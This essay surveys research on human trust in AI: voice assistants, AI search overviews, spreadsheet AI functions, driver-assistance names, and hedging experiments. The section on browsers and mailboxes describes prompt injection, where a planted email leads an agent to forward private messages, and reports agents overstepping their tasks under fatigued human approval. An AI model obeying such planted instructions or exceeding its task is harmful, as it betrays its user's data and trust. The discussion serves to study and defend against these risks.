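The team used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that tests whether the relationships in the data fit a proposed chain of causes. A good fit doesn't prove that the chain is right. People who worry less about security may find voice assistants more enjoyable, and people who like an assistant may describe it as more human. To establish cause, the researchers would have needed to assign people different voices at random. The headline's claim that human-like design "helps users disregard security risks" is therefore stronger than a survey can support.

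A friendly voice is poor evidence of where a company stores its recordings. But the survey also didn't compare people's worries with the real risk, so it can't show whether those who enjoyed their assistants trusted them too much.

The link with people's intention to stop using an assistant is more relevant to adoption. It suggests that a pleasant voice may help keep users. However, the assistants of the 2010s also had human-like voices, and people still used them mostly for menial tasks.

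### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

The experiments on spoken answers lasted minutes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT‑4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and also to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

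According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI instructed the engaging version to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions, and the neutral version to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and to keep its emotions in check. The model therefore used different words as well as a different tone, and the trial can't separate their effects.

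At the end, participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use. The table gives the main comparisons, with questionnaire results adjusted for people's starting scores and how long they used the chatbot.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
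|---|---|---|---|
| Average use per day | 4.35 minutes | 5.56 minutes | 6.16 minutes |
| Loneliness, compared with text | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence, compared with text | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use, compared with text | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Replies showing empathy | 47% | 29% | 43% |

People spent 42% longer with the engaging voice than with text. Listening takes longer than reading, which may explain some of the difference, but not why they also spent longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one. This supports the idea that an appealing voice gets people to use a system more.

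For the same amount of daily use, the voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. The differences are very small on scales of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 1 to 5 for dependence. They are also hard to interpret, because voice led people to use the chatbot for longer and heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent. Comparing people at equal use therefore leaves out one way in which voice might do harm. The advantages also faded among heavy users, and heavy users of the neutral voice reported more problematic use and less contact with others than heavy users of text. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

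Fang and colleagues found that text conversations were more emotional than conversations with a human voice. Text users also disclosed more, perhaps because people can type privately on a bus. The researchers also suggest that text users can imagine whatever voice suits them. Automated classifiers flagged the engaging voice for ignoring users' boundaries in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. The researchers think the voice may have cut people off before they finished their thoughts, which could explain some of these failures.

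None of these outcomes measures whether people's trust was accurate. A person can be emotionally dependent on a chatbot and still check its facts, or may use it for only a minute a day and believe a false answer. Many of the conversations also had no right answer. For example, one prompt asked for help reflecting on what the user was most grateful for. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot at the end, and those who trusted it more were also more dependent on it, but the researchers didn't compare these ratings with how often the chatbot was right.

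The voice may have affected accuracy indirectly, by changing what people talked about. Users of the engaging voice made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions, while users of the neutral voice sought more advice. Giving a chatbot a more engaging voice may therefore change how much the chatbot's mistakes matter, even if it doesn't make more of them.

### What developers' own researchers recommend

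Some of the clearest warnings about voice have come from people who work for AI developers. Cohn and colleagues recommend using a voice only when the model is likely to be right, and otherwise adding audible signs of uncertainty. They also suggest that a more persuasive voice might help patients keep to a treatment plan. Fang and colleagues, four of whom worked at OpenAI, warn that voice could foster dependence if companies don't manage it carefully. These researchers' conclusions don't commit Google or OpenAI to anything.

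Cohn and colleagues note that Apple's guidelines for Siri once advised designers to avoid personal pronouns. ChatGPT and similar systems use "I" freely. Voice products have since become more human-like in other ways, such as GPT‑Live's murmurs, but an audible sign of doubt would be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

### Should AI voices sound robotic?

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Barath Raghavan propose that every talking AI should sound artificial. They argue that people need to know whether they are dealing with a person or with a machine whose agenda someone else has set. A spoken label wouldn't be enough, because people may hear only a second of audio or not know the language.

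Schneier and Raghavan propose making AI voices sound robotic with a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices. It multiplies the voice by a steady low tone, which splits each frequency in the voice into two. With a 30 Hz tone, a 200 Hz component becomes one at 170 Hz and another at 230 Hz. They suggest a standard tone of perhaps 30 to 80 Hz and a minimum strength of around 20%. The effect takes little computation, works in real time, and doesn't limit what the AI can say, and they say it leaves speech intelligible.

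Some of the blog's readers disagreed after listening to the samples. One with slightly impaired hearing found the stronger version almost too garbled to understand, and another found the effect painful through headphones. Several thought it sounded more like a bad connection than a robot. If so, a listener might blame the phone line and still believe she was talking to a person. A few comments are weak evidence, but Schneier and Raghavan don't report testing the effect. The distortion would be hardest on people who depend on speech, such as a blind person who listens to an assistant for hours a day.

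There is also an argument for robotic voices in medicine. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite Milford and colleagues, who want AI for patients to be clearly non-human, partly because human-like designs bring in cultural biases about who looks trustworthy. But knowing that a voice is artificial doesn't tell a patient whether its advice is right. People who open a voice assistant already know they are talking to a machine, and participants in the diagnosis experiment followed the mechanical voice about as often as the human-like one. The mechanical voice didn't use a ring modulator, and a harsher effect like that might have made participants more careful, or might only have annoyed them more.

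The proposal makes more sense for phone calls, where people may not know whether a person or an AI is calling. Schneier and Raghavan accept that it wouldn't stop criminals. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* describes a Californian mother who wired $5,400 to a man after he played her what sounded like her panicked daughter, who was in fact at work. If honest companies made their AI voices robotic, people might treat a natural voice as proof of a human caller, much as some shoppers treated the browser padlock as proof of an honest shop.

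Legitimate businesses could also use cloned voices to persuade. Nautilus reports research finding that people are more easily persuaded by voices similar to their own, and a company could imitate such voices in its marketing. A robotic effect would reveal that the voice was artificial, though nobody has shown that this would make it less persuasive. One of the blog's readers suggested that a bot could instead begin each call by saying that it isn't a person. That would be more pleasant to hear than a robotic effect, but someone who took over the phone halfway through would miss the announcement.

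## What do ordinary tools hide when AI is built into them?

When people misjudge AI in a search box or a spreadsheet, it is usually because they expect it to behave like the tools they know, not because they picture a person. Those tools give repeatable results and have visible faults. A formula with a missing bracket produces an error message, and a car with a flat tyre pulls to one side. Someone used to such tools can reasonably take a clean result as a sign that nothing went wrong, but a language model's mistakes usually come without an error message.

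Building AI into an existing tool also changes how people come to use it. ChatGPT's users chose to open it, but Google puts its AI Overviews, answers written by its Gemini model, above the ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion users and suggests that many of them may not realize a machine wrote the answer. Adding AI to an existing tool is clearly a fast way to reach people, but this kind of growth is little evidence of whether they wanted it.

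### From a list of pages to one answer

A traditional search for a remedy returns a ranked list of pages, and the reader can see that one comes from a hospital and another from a shop that sells the remedy. For an AI Overview, Google's system retrieves pages and a model combines them into a single answer with links, so the model has already done most of the choosing and comparing.

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026. An AI overview appeared for 14% of them, but for 65% of those phrased as questions. The typical overview cited eight pages. On average, 30% of the sites an overview cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, so someone who reads only those results can miss some of the overview's sources.

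The cited sites were more credible on average than the first page as a whole, which included many social media posts. They were slightly less credible than the top three results, which people are most likely to read. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied.

### How often the answers are wrong

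An AI search answer can be true or false whether or not the linked pages support it. The AI company Oumi measured both accuracy and support for the *New York Times*, using 4,326 searches from a standard test of factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the overviews were correct in October and 91% the following February, after Google upgraded the model. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages could not confirm rose from 37% to 56%.

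By these figures, a user who followed the links could have confirmed about 54 of every 100 answers before the upgrade and about 40 after it, even though the answers had become more accurate. Google said the study had "serious holes", and The Decoder points out that the study didn't test whether ordinary search results would have served people better.

Xu and colleagues broke the overviews in their sample into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Most of the unsupported claims did not appear in any cited page, but a cited page contradicted 2.7% of all claims. The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers did not read cited videos and social media posts. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

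Two studies differ widely on how often cited pages support answers to health questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4% of them. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. One overview's advice to a parent was to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but this advice was not in any of the cited pages. In the health searches by Xu and colleagues, the cited pages supported about 95% of claims.

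This gap is at least partly due to differences in method. Xu and colleagues used popular search terms, most of them a few words long, and counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it. Agnoli and colleagues used detailed questions with a median length of 31 words, and checked each statement against the pages cited for it. The second result is probably more relevant to someone who describes her symptoms at length.

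Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against lists of what doctors thought a good answer should contain. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. A language model did the scoring, though in a sample it agreed with doctors slightly more than they agreed with each other. Completeness scores were low partly because the overviews answered in under 300 words. More seriously, for some questions doctors had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews answering those questions made such a claim.

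An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported it. Overviews on high-risk questions were also more likely to have no links (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions), though users can at least notice when links are missing.

### What a link does to trust

Google puts links in its AI answers, which encourages users to treat them as they would a referenced article. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes an experiment with 4,927 American adults that tested how such links affect trust. Everyone saw the same nine answers from Google's AI to questions such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. Participants rated the answers from 1 to 7 on qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

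One group saw plain text and was told that AI had written it. A second saw the same text in the box Google uses for excerpts from web pages and was told that AI had not written it. Other groups saw the AI version with additions such as links or colours marking how certain each statement was.

| Difference from the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
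| AI answer with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with uncertainty colours | −0.16 | −0.18 |

Links raised trust by about a tenth of a point, a small but reliable effect. For seven of the nine answers, the researchers also prepared a version with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with a bad link than with good ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had links spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked slightly more, but they showed no sign of noticing the bad ones.

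Replacing a link did not make the text less accurate, so this comparison alone doesn't show that links make people believe false answers. But one of Google's original answers contained a serious mistake. Its government policies for fighting inflation included higher spending and lower taxes, and it cited an article about fighting *deflation*. Adding links reliably raised trust in this flawed answer. People also trusted it more when it looked like an ordinary search result than when they knew it came from AI. This is only one answer, and the researchers had not planned to use it as a test of false information.

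Across all nine answers, the ordinary search format had little effect on trust. Li and Aral repeatedly reshuffled participants among the groups to see how large a difference chance could produce, and the observed difference of 0.04 was well within that range. The greater willingness to share was harder to explain by chance. If an answer is correct, refusing to share it because AI wrote it is closer to under-reliance than to healthy caution. The comparison changed both the format and what people were told about the author, so it can't separate their effects.

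The link shows that the AI cited a page, but users may take it as a sign that someone has checked the answer. The browser padlock can mislead users in a similar way.

### A spreadsheet column that changes by itself

The results of Excel's COPILOT function could change when they were recalculated. Microsoft meant the function for summarizing and classifying text, and advised against using it for financial reporting or legal work. This distinction is sensible but hard to maintain in a spreadsheet, where people usually classify things so they can count them.

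Suppose a hotel manager has such a function label five guest reviews as positive or negative. An ordinary Excel formula then calculates the share that are positive. Over three calculations, the results might look like this:

| Review | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless room, lovely staff | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Cold breakfast, rude waiter | Negative | Negative | Negative |
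| Small room, but we'd come back | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| We left a day early | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Fine for one night | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| **Share positive** | **60%** | **40%** | **40%** |

If the staff get a bonus when at least half of the reviews are positive, they qualify after the first calculation but not the second, though nobody has edited a review. The counting formula works correctly throughout. Between the second and third calculations, two labels change in opposite directions, so the total stays the same and the manager has no reason to check the labels.

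In a long column, some labels will almost certainly change on recalculation. If 50 of a thousand reviews are borderline, and each has a 10% chance of getting a different label, five will change on average. The chance that none will change is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Microsoft also warned that results might change as it improved the model, even if the inputs stayed the same, so a better model could alter last year's figures. It advised people who didn't want this to paste the results back as fixed values. This stops the labels from changing, but it also removes the formula, which was the clearest sign to a colleague that a model had produced the labels.

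Google's AI function for Sheets has the opposite weakness, because its text can go out of date. The cell usually shows when this has happened, but Google explains that no notice appears if the user built the prompt by joining cells with "&" and those cells later change. Users also can't undo the function and can only generate a new answer, although spreadsheet users rely on "undo" whenever they try something risky.

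Office Watch's *Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* predicted that some people would ask the model for the average of a column when they should have used Excel's own function. This is plausible, but Office Watch did not count how often it happened. Excel warned users that AI-generated content might be incorrect. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()*, the warning appeared with every call, so it could not help anyone tell wrong answers from right ones.

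Microsoft gave no technical reason for withdrawing the function, and Office Watch only guesses at cost, legal risk or security, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that users had been misled. Office Watch also complains that the chat panel is no replacement, because someone has to read its answer, judge it and paste it in by hand, though that inconvenience may improve accuracy.

### Browsers and mailboxes that act

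A traditional browser opens the pages its user asks for, but an AI agent in a browser can also read a page, decide what to do next and click on things itself, often while signed in to the user's accounts. The window may look almost the same, but some old precautions no longer work.

A common rule for email is that a suspicious message does no harm if you don't click on anything or reply. That may not be true once an AI agent reads the mailbox. A message may contain instructions meant for the agent, which may follow them because the user's request and the stranger's message both reach it as text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A misled agent can do whatever the user has permitted it to do, which might include forwarding private messages.

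Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when an agent has been compromised. Their 303 participants worked with agents on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or handling mail in a simulated webmail program. Although 75.3% felt confident they could recognize AI risks, only 8.6% noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly. Technical experts did worse in some tasks because they paid more attention to the agent's process than to what it produced.

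The researchers suggest that delegating changes what people watch for. People who receive an unexpected email ask whether it is safe, but after giving an agent a job, they mostly ask whether it is done. This change may explain the result better than the mailbox's familiar look. Every participant worked with an agent in a realistic setting, so the experiment can't show whether a less familiar interface would have made them more careful. The participants also had none of their own mail at stake.

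People can also fear the wrong things. In a small interview study in *PrivWeb* (2025), some participants mistakenly believed that agents working on their screens could collect internal company files from their laptops. Others assumed, without evidence either way, that companies were storing their data or training models on it. A user with beliefs like these might stop an agent from doing something harmless but let it read a web page that contains hidden instructions.

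Even people who build software only partly understand the AI agents they use, and the general public probably understands less. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see and review, such as changed files and logs. They were much less sure how agents made decisions or used data.

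Many agents ask for permission before they act, in a form users know from phone apps. But while an app asks for one kind of access, such as to the camera, a coding agent may ask to run a command it has just chosen, so the user has to work out what the command does and whether it fits the job. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue more than a settled preference. They cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When the agent overstepped its task, a human had usually approved the action.

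Products that look similar may also ask for permission at different points. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stopped for approval before sensitive operations, while Perplexity's Comet browser continued on its own once the user had started it. Either company may have changed this since. An agent can also surprise its user without anyone having tampered with it, as He, Shorrer and Xia found when people tried to predict an AI's choices about money.

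### What "Autopilot" adds to a car

Driver-assistance systems can steer a car and control its speed, but most require the driver to keep watching the road. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five of them. AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology* reports that the institute gave people only the systems' names, without the car brands, and asked each person about two names chosen at random.

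In a survey on the names of driver-assistance systems, 48% of those asked about "Autopilot", the name Tesla uses, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, and 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap, according to Autoblog (2019). Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* reports that 33% thought taking their hands off the wheel would be safe with Nissan's "ProPilot Assist", and 21% with "Traffic Jam Assist", a name used by Audi and Acura. "Autopilot" also ranked highest for every other behaviour in the survey.

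The systems' real abilities can't explain these differences, because the participants weren't told what the systems did. All five required attentive drivers, and The Truth About Cars' *Some Drivers Still Oblivious About Automated Systems, IIHS Faults the Name Game* (2019) notes that none could reliably handle steering and speed in every situation. A name can make people expect too little as well as too much. Only Cadillac's "Super Cruise" allowed hands-free driving, but just 27% of participants thought it was safe to let go of the wheel while using it.

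The name "Autopilot" accounts for only part of the 48%, because 21% thought they could let go of the wheel even when the system had a modest name like "Traffic Jam Assist". The difference of 27 percentage points is a better estimate of how much the name "Autopilot" raises people's expectations compared with a plainer one.

Tesla objected that the survey didn't represent its owners, who receive instructions in the car before and during use. The company also told Digital Trends that if the institute opposed "Autopilot", "presumably they are equally opposed to the name automobile". The point about owners is fair, since they may learn things they couldn't infer from the name. But David Harkey, the institute's president, said that Tesla's manual already described the steering as a "hands-on feature" and that the message clearly hadn't reached everybody (Insurance Journal, 2019).

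The survey didn't put anyone in a car, so it can't measure the effect of a familiar cabin, which could go either way. A steering wheel and pedals may remind a driver that she is still in charge. But from her seat, a road the system can handle may look just like one it can't. To separate the effect of the system's name from that of the cabin layout, researchers could keep the same assistance system and vary the two independently, then record where drivers look and how quickly they take over.

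California acted on the names without such an experiment. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising in 2023, and an administrative judge heard the case in July 2025. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced on 16 December that the department had adopted the judge's finding that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading descriptions of systems that could not drive by themselves. The department reduced the judge's proposed penalties and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "autopilot" or have its licence to sell cars in the state suspended for 30 days.

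Tesla had already renamed the more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV said the company had stopped using the Autopilot brand in California and made it clearer when drivers needed to supervise. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla therefore avoided the suspension.

The ruling is weaker evidence about names than the survey, because Tesla's marketing also described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The case did not measure how the name affected anyone's driving. The change in California could now help researchers measure this effect by comparing new owners who bought similar cars before and after it. They would need to account for the many buyers who already knew the old name.

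### The case for presenting AI as a tool

Presenting AI as a tool also has advantages. A spreadsheet function with no name or small talk gives its user less reason to wonder whether it has feelings. Chen and colleagues showed people a video presenting AI as a tool, and it did not make them accept a model's answers more often, though years of using a real spreadsheet might have a stronger effect.

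A tool can also make clear who is responsible for the result. According to Google, when someone inserts AI-generated text into Google Sheets, the version history records the edit as theirs. A colleague who finds a mistake knows whom to ask, and the person who inserted the text has a reason to read it first. If the history named the AI as the author, people might feel that the mistake was nobody's fault. But the history alone may not show which words that person wrote.

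Familiar tools often come with ways to check or override the AI. Searchers can scroll down to the ordinary results, drivers can brake, and accountants can inspect a formula a model wrote. These are substantial advantages over a bare chat window. They help most when a mistake shows up in time and when checking is less work than doing the job without AI. A parent searching after a child's fall may accept full responsibility for checking the AI's advice, then find that none of the linked pages mentions the advice.

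## Which designs bring trust closer to what a system can do?

A designer could easily make people trust an AI system less, for example by printing "This may be wrong" in red above every answer. Whether the warning helps depends on which answers people then reject.

The trusting user from earlier accepted all 80 of a model's right answers and 15 of its 20 wrong ones. If the red warning led her to accept 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, both acceptance rates would fall by 25 percentage points, and she would lose 20 right answers to avoid 5 wrong ones. If another design led her to accept 76 right answers and 5 wrong ones, she would lose 4 to avoid 10. A useful remedy lowers the acceptance rate for wrong answers more than the rate for right ones. Many people have proposed remedies, but few have measured both rates.

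### The confidence that users don't see

A language model's calculations contain some information about how likely its answer is to be right. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the model gives each option a probability, and options with a higher probability tend to be correct more often. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

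One of their measures is calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by confidence and adds up, over all the groups,

(the group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|.

Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of ten answers and 60% confident in each of another ten, and six answers in each group are correct. Her confidence differs from her accuracy by 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second, so her calibration error is the average, 0.15. The other measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would score 50%.

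| Discrimination | GPT‑3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT‑4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's internal confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Users reading its normal explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |

Users' confidence also had a much larger calibration error than the models' own confidence, mostly because people thought the models were right more often than they were. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People would probably overestimate a model less on everyday questions.

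In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% when people saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shortening every answer would therefore lower people's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, without helping them tell the two apart.

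Matching the wording to the model's confidence worked better. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the cases where the wording a participant saw happened to match, such as "I am not sure" for an answer the model gave a low probability. In these cases, participants' calibration error was much smaller, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for all three models.

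But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. Across those experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Learning that a model is unsure about a physics problem doesn't give someone the knowledge to solve it. To benefit from the warning, they need another source for the answer or the option to skip the question.

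### What happens when an AI hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone search the internet. Most participants also saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while for another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

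| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| Impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI (gave the same answer unaided) | 77.9% | 35.3% |

When the system used first-person hedges, people accepted about 15 percentage points fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. Kim and colleagues had not planned to analyze right and wrong answers separately, but their planned analysis also showed a benefit, with overall accuracy rising from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges helped less, and their effect on overall accuracy could have been due to chance.

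The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so "I'm not sure" was as likely to appear before a right answer as before a wrong one. The hedges probably worked by making people check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Checking can expose a wrong answer and will usually confirm a right one. The hedges also seem to have made people in this group more cautious about unhedged answers, since they rejected more of the wrong ones than the group without hedges did.

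Random hedging would be a poor policy for a more reliable system. In the impersonal group, hedging an answer reduced acceptance by about 15 percentage points if it was wrong and 12 if it was right. That is tolerable when half of the answers are wrong. But if an assistant were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, hedging 1,000 answers at random would stop them from accepting about 15 wrong ones and 105 right ones. People might well react differently to an assistant that was usually right, but it is hard to keep them from rejecting many right answers unless the hedges fall mostly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

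The people without AI did best, with 74.2% of their answers correct, and took less time. The hedges reduced the damage from a system that was wrong half of the time, but they didn't make it worth consulting.

### Can models tell users when they are unsure?

Language models still can't reliably judge their own answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested commercially available models and found that, like people, they are on average more confident than accurate, although models that reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates. Phrases such as "I think" and "probably" also often don't match a model's internal confidence, according to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026).

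*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews similar findings. In one study it cites, models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of their quality. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A patient frightened by a test result may therefore get less information about the odds than someone who asks out of curiosity.

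Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's wording expresses more confidence than its internal calculations support. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. Also, once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. To correct this, the researchers ran the model twice. They measured its internal confidence after the first run, then told it how confident to sound in the second. This method requires an extra run for each answer and is only as reliable as the model's internal confidence.

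The effect of a hedge also depends on the rest of the conversation. *Rel-A.I* (2024) found that people relied differently on the same expression of certainty depending on the model's warmth, their earlier exchanges with it, and the subject of the question. A phrase that makes users of a medical search tool check an answer may do little in a friendly chat about cooking. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, recommends first-person hedges based on the experiment by Kim and colleagues. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with the system's intended users.

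### Making the text less human

Designers can also remove the features that make a chatbot sound like a person. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 Americans to rewrite chatbot replies to seem less human. Participants deleted "I think", apologies, compliments and questions about the user's feelings. One changed "I'm ready!" to "I'm prepared for input." The researchers combined these edits with earlier proposals to list 28 kinds of change.

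Some of these changes would make trust harder to calibrate. Participants often removed words such as "maybe" because doubt seemed human to them, and one saw "Confidence: 100%" as a sign of a mind judging itself. A designer who followed their edits too closely would remove the hedges that helped people in the medical experiment. But making a chatbot seem less human may not conflict much with calibrating trust in practice. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges did not make the system seem more human, so a chatbot can drop "Happy to help!" and keep "I'm not sure".

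Edits meant to make text seem less human can also leave human claims in place. Where a chatbot claimed to have been a teenager between 2008 and 2012, one participant only replaced "teenager" with "AI", which still implies that the chatbot had a childhood. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed such changes, only five had tested whether the changes made the text seem less human. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues didn't test whether their own list of changes affected reliance.

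The experiment in *The Decision to Verify* comes closer, because it compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one. Its 199 participants answered six obscure questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people (a tigress from Champawat in India, though the chatbot said the *Anopheles* mosquito). Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and could consult any other source. The neutral chatbot influenced people less when it was wrong, which is the kind of improvement the test requires, but this result comes from one pair of chatbots and six questions. Participants also still relied too much on the chatbots even though they could check the answers. A neutral tone is therefore at best a partial remedy, since plain text, like a robotic voice, contains no clue about which answers are wrong.

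Companies may worry that users will dislike a plainer chatbot. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, looked for this preference in more than 400,000 examples from existing datasets. They scored each text by using GPT‑2, an early language model, to calculate

log [P("he said" or "she said" + text) / P("it said" + text)],

where P is the probability that GPT‑2 gives to the words. "Hello!" gets a positive score because people say hello more often than things do, while computer code gets a negative one. People tended to prefer the reply with the lower score. The gap was small, at about 4% in the dataset where it was largest, and it reversed for greetings, where people preferred slightly more human replies.

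Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky then trained a small open model to sound less human, using 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the less human one. When shown replies from both versions, people chose the new version 40% of the time and the original 36%, a difference well within chance. Some people liked the original's friendliness. Others found the new version more concise, and one objected to an AI "implying that it's sorry". The results suggest that developers could remove much of the human-like tone without making users less satisfied, but the study didn't measure whether users believed fewer false answers.

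Changing how companies and journalists describe AI systems may achieve less than changing how the systems write. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared human-like and plain descriptions of these systems. For recommendation systems, most of the evidence favoured no effect on people's views, and for language models the evidence was mostly inconclusive.

### Machinery, parrots and silicone eyes

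So and colleagues want designers to replace the image of a person at the other end of a chat. Some of their alternatives reveal more about how the system works. An interface might resemble a power generator and show how much energy each answer uses, or resemble a data centre and show the data behind the conversation. They cite TalkTuner, a dashboard that displays what a chatbot's model has inferred about its user. They also suggest replacing the blinking dots that users see while waiting for an answer with animations that explain part of the process.

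Designs at the other end are so human that they become uncomfortable. Eyecam is a webcam set in silicone flesh, with a motorised eye that moves and blinks. Another interface, imagined by So and colleagues, is an employee who claps loudly after everything the user types. They borrow the idea from the German playwright Bertolt Brecht, who made familiar things look strange to try to stop audiences from losing themselves in a story. A user who finds the applause absurd might notice how often ordinary chatbots praise her questions.

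Other designs use an object in place of a person. One puts a music-generating AI inside a boombox that responds to dancing. Another is a feathered parrot that sits on the user's shoulder to remind them that the system imitates language.

These designs are proposals that So and colleagues haven't tested for their effect on reliance. They leave usability tests and larger behavioural studies to future work. Some of the designs seem unlikely to help people separate right answers from wrong ones. An energy meter could make someone think about the environmental impact of a question, but a false answer may use as much energy as a true one. A dashboard like TalkTuner is more promising in this respect. If a woman who isn't a nurse asks about a drug dose and sees that the model has classified her as one, she has a specific reason to doubt the answer.

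### Second opinions, compulsory checks and forms

Showing users a second answer can reveal a mistake they would miss if they saw only one confident answer. Research cited by So and colleagues found that showing people several responses encouraged critical thinking and reduced over-reliance. How well this works should depend on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose two models answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, each gets 80 right, and a user accepts an answer only when both models agree.

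| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No second model | 80 | 20 |
| Second model's mistakes are unrelated | 64 | 4 |
| Second model shares half of the mistakes | 70 | 10 |

Both versions pass the test, because the share of wrong answers she accepts falls much further than the share of right ones. But she leaves 20 or 32 questions unanswered and has to settle them another way. When the models share mistakes, she is also falsely reassured more often. In the quiz experiment *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams were much more likely to go wrong when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

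In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Participants chose their own sources, so consulting another AI may not have caused the higher accuracy. Those who thought to do so may already have been better at this kind of question.

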